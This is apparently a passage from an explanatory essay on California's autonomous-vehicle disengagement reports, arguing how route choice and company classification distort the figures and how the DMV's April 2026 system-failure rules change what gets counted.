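The choice of routes affects the rate just as much. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 2,000 miles in a city and one every 50,000 on a motorway. A company that does 90% of its testing in the city will report about 2,200 miles per disengagement, while one that does 10% there will report about 14,700. A company could improve its rate by testing its cars on easier roads, but they would also learn less there.

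Changes in one company's rate over time are easier to interpret than a comparison with its rivals, but they can mislead for the same reasons. Nuro's rate fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which Consumer Watchdog treats as a sign of poor performance. That may be right, but Nuro may also have moved to harder routes or told its drivers to be more careful, and the rate does not distinguish between these explanations. A fall that large is a good reason to ask the company what changed.

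People have measured safety by disengagements partly because serious crashes are too rare to use instead. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Consumer Watchdog, fully autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Nuro drove fewer than 160,000 miles in 2025. A test programme of that size can produce hundreds of disengagements, but too few serious crashes to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

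### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new regulations for automated vehicles that end the yearly disengagement reports. Some of the regulations took effect immediately, and others will be phased in. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies will report system failures, hard braking, immobilized vehicles, the miles they drive and more details of collisions.

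In their place, a company must report when a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The DMV defines the failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of that work.

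The change came out of public consultation. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that stakeholders wanted reports of system failures instead of disengagements, because companies were spending effort on reporting routine events unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that the new ones should reflect how the system performs rather than "operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

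The examples above support this argument. If only takeovers in which the car's plan was dangerous count, the cautious company and the patient one both report 50,000 miles per failure, as they should. A test driver who takes over whenever she has a doubt no longer makes her employer look bad. Counting this way also removes an incentive, like the one Tesla created with its streak counter, to delay takeovers to get a better number.

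But the DMV's account of the old rule is broader than the rule's wording. The *Final Statement of Reasons* describes section 227.50 as requiring companies to report any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The old definition covered a deactivation when the technology had failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. A driver who switched to manual to stop for lunch met neither condition. For a precautionary takeover, somebody had to judge whether safety had required it.

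Companies may have reported more than the definition required, which would explain the DMV's description, or they may have differed on which takeovers it covered. In either case, the old figures already depended on what each company thought about its drivers' reasons, so they were not simply a count of every time the automation stopped.

### Who decides what the reason was

The company makes that judgement under both rules, but it now has to decide whether the system had failed rather than whether safety required the takeover.

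Suppose a test car predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb. She steps out, and the test driver brakes because the car has not. Every sensor and computer worked as designed. The old definition covered this takeover, since safety required it. Under the new one, whether it counts depends on whether a bad prediction is a "malfunction or degradation". The DMV wants to capture "actual performance issues", which suggests that a bad prediction should count, but a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave the takeover out of its report. The takeover might still appear in the hard-braking data, but if the driver had steered round the pedestrian, there might have been no hard braking.

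Companies also now have more reason to choose the lenient reading. The new regulations let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it, and frequent failures could help justify a restriction.

Tesla's drivers had no such interest when they answered the menu, and they knew why they had taken over. Their answers were still poor, because they had to choose from a short list, many wanted only to clear the screen, and they gained little by being accurate. Test drivers are paid to stay attentive and can write a proper note, so their reasons should be better evidence. But the DMV will receive the company's classification of what happened, and a driver's note would help an outsider only if somebody could compare it with that classification.

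This is the best argument for keeping the old count alongside the new one. Suppose two companies each drive a million miles and each report five system failures. One had 10 takeovers for any safety reason, and the other had 400, of which it classed 395 as precautions. Under the new rules, their reports of system failures look identical. If the DMV had both numbers, it could ask the second company for recordings of a random sample of the 395, to check whether its drivers are cautious or the company is calling its software's mistakes precautions.

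The new regulations let the DMV request information about particular incidents, but it has to know that an incident happened before it can ask. Keeping the count would mean some extra work for companies, though they had been doing that work for years. The DMV could also avoid encouraging the misleading rankings by publishing the total next to the number of failures and the kinds of road the cars had driven on, and by leaving out miles per disengagement.
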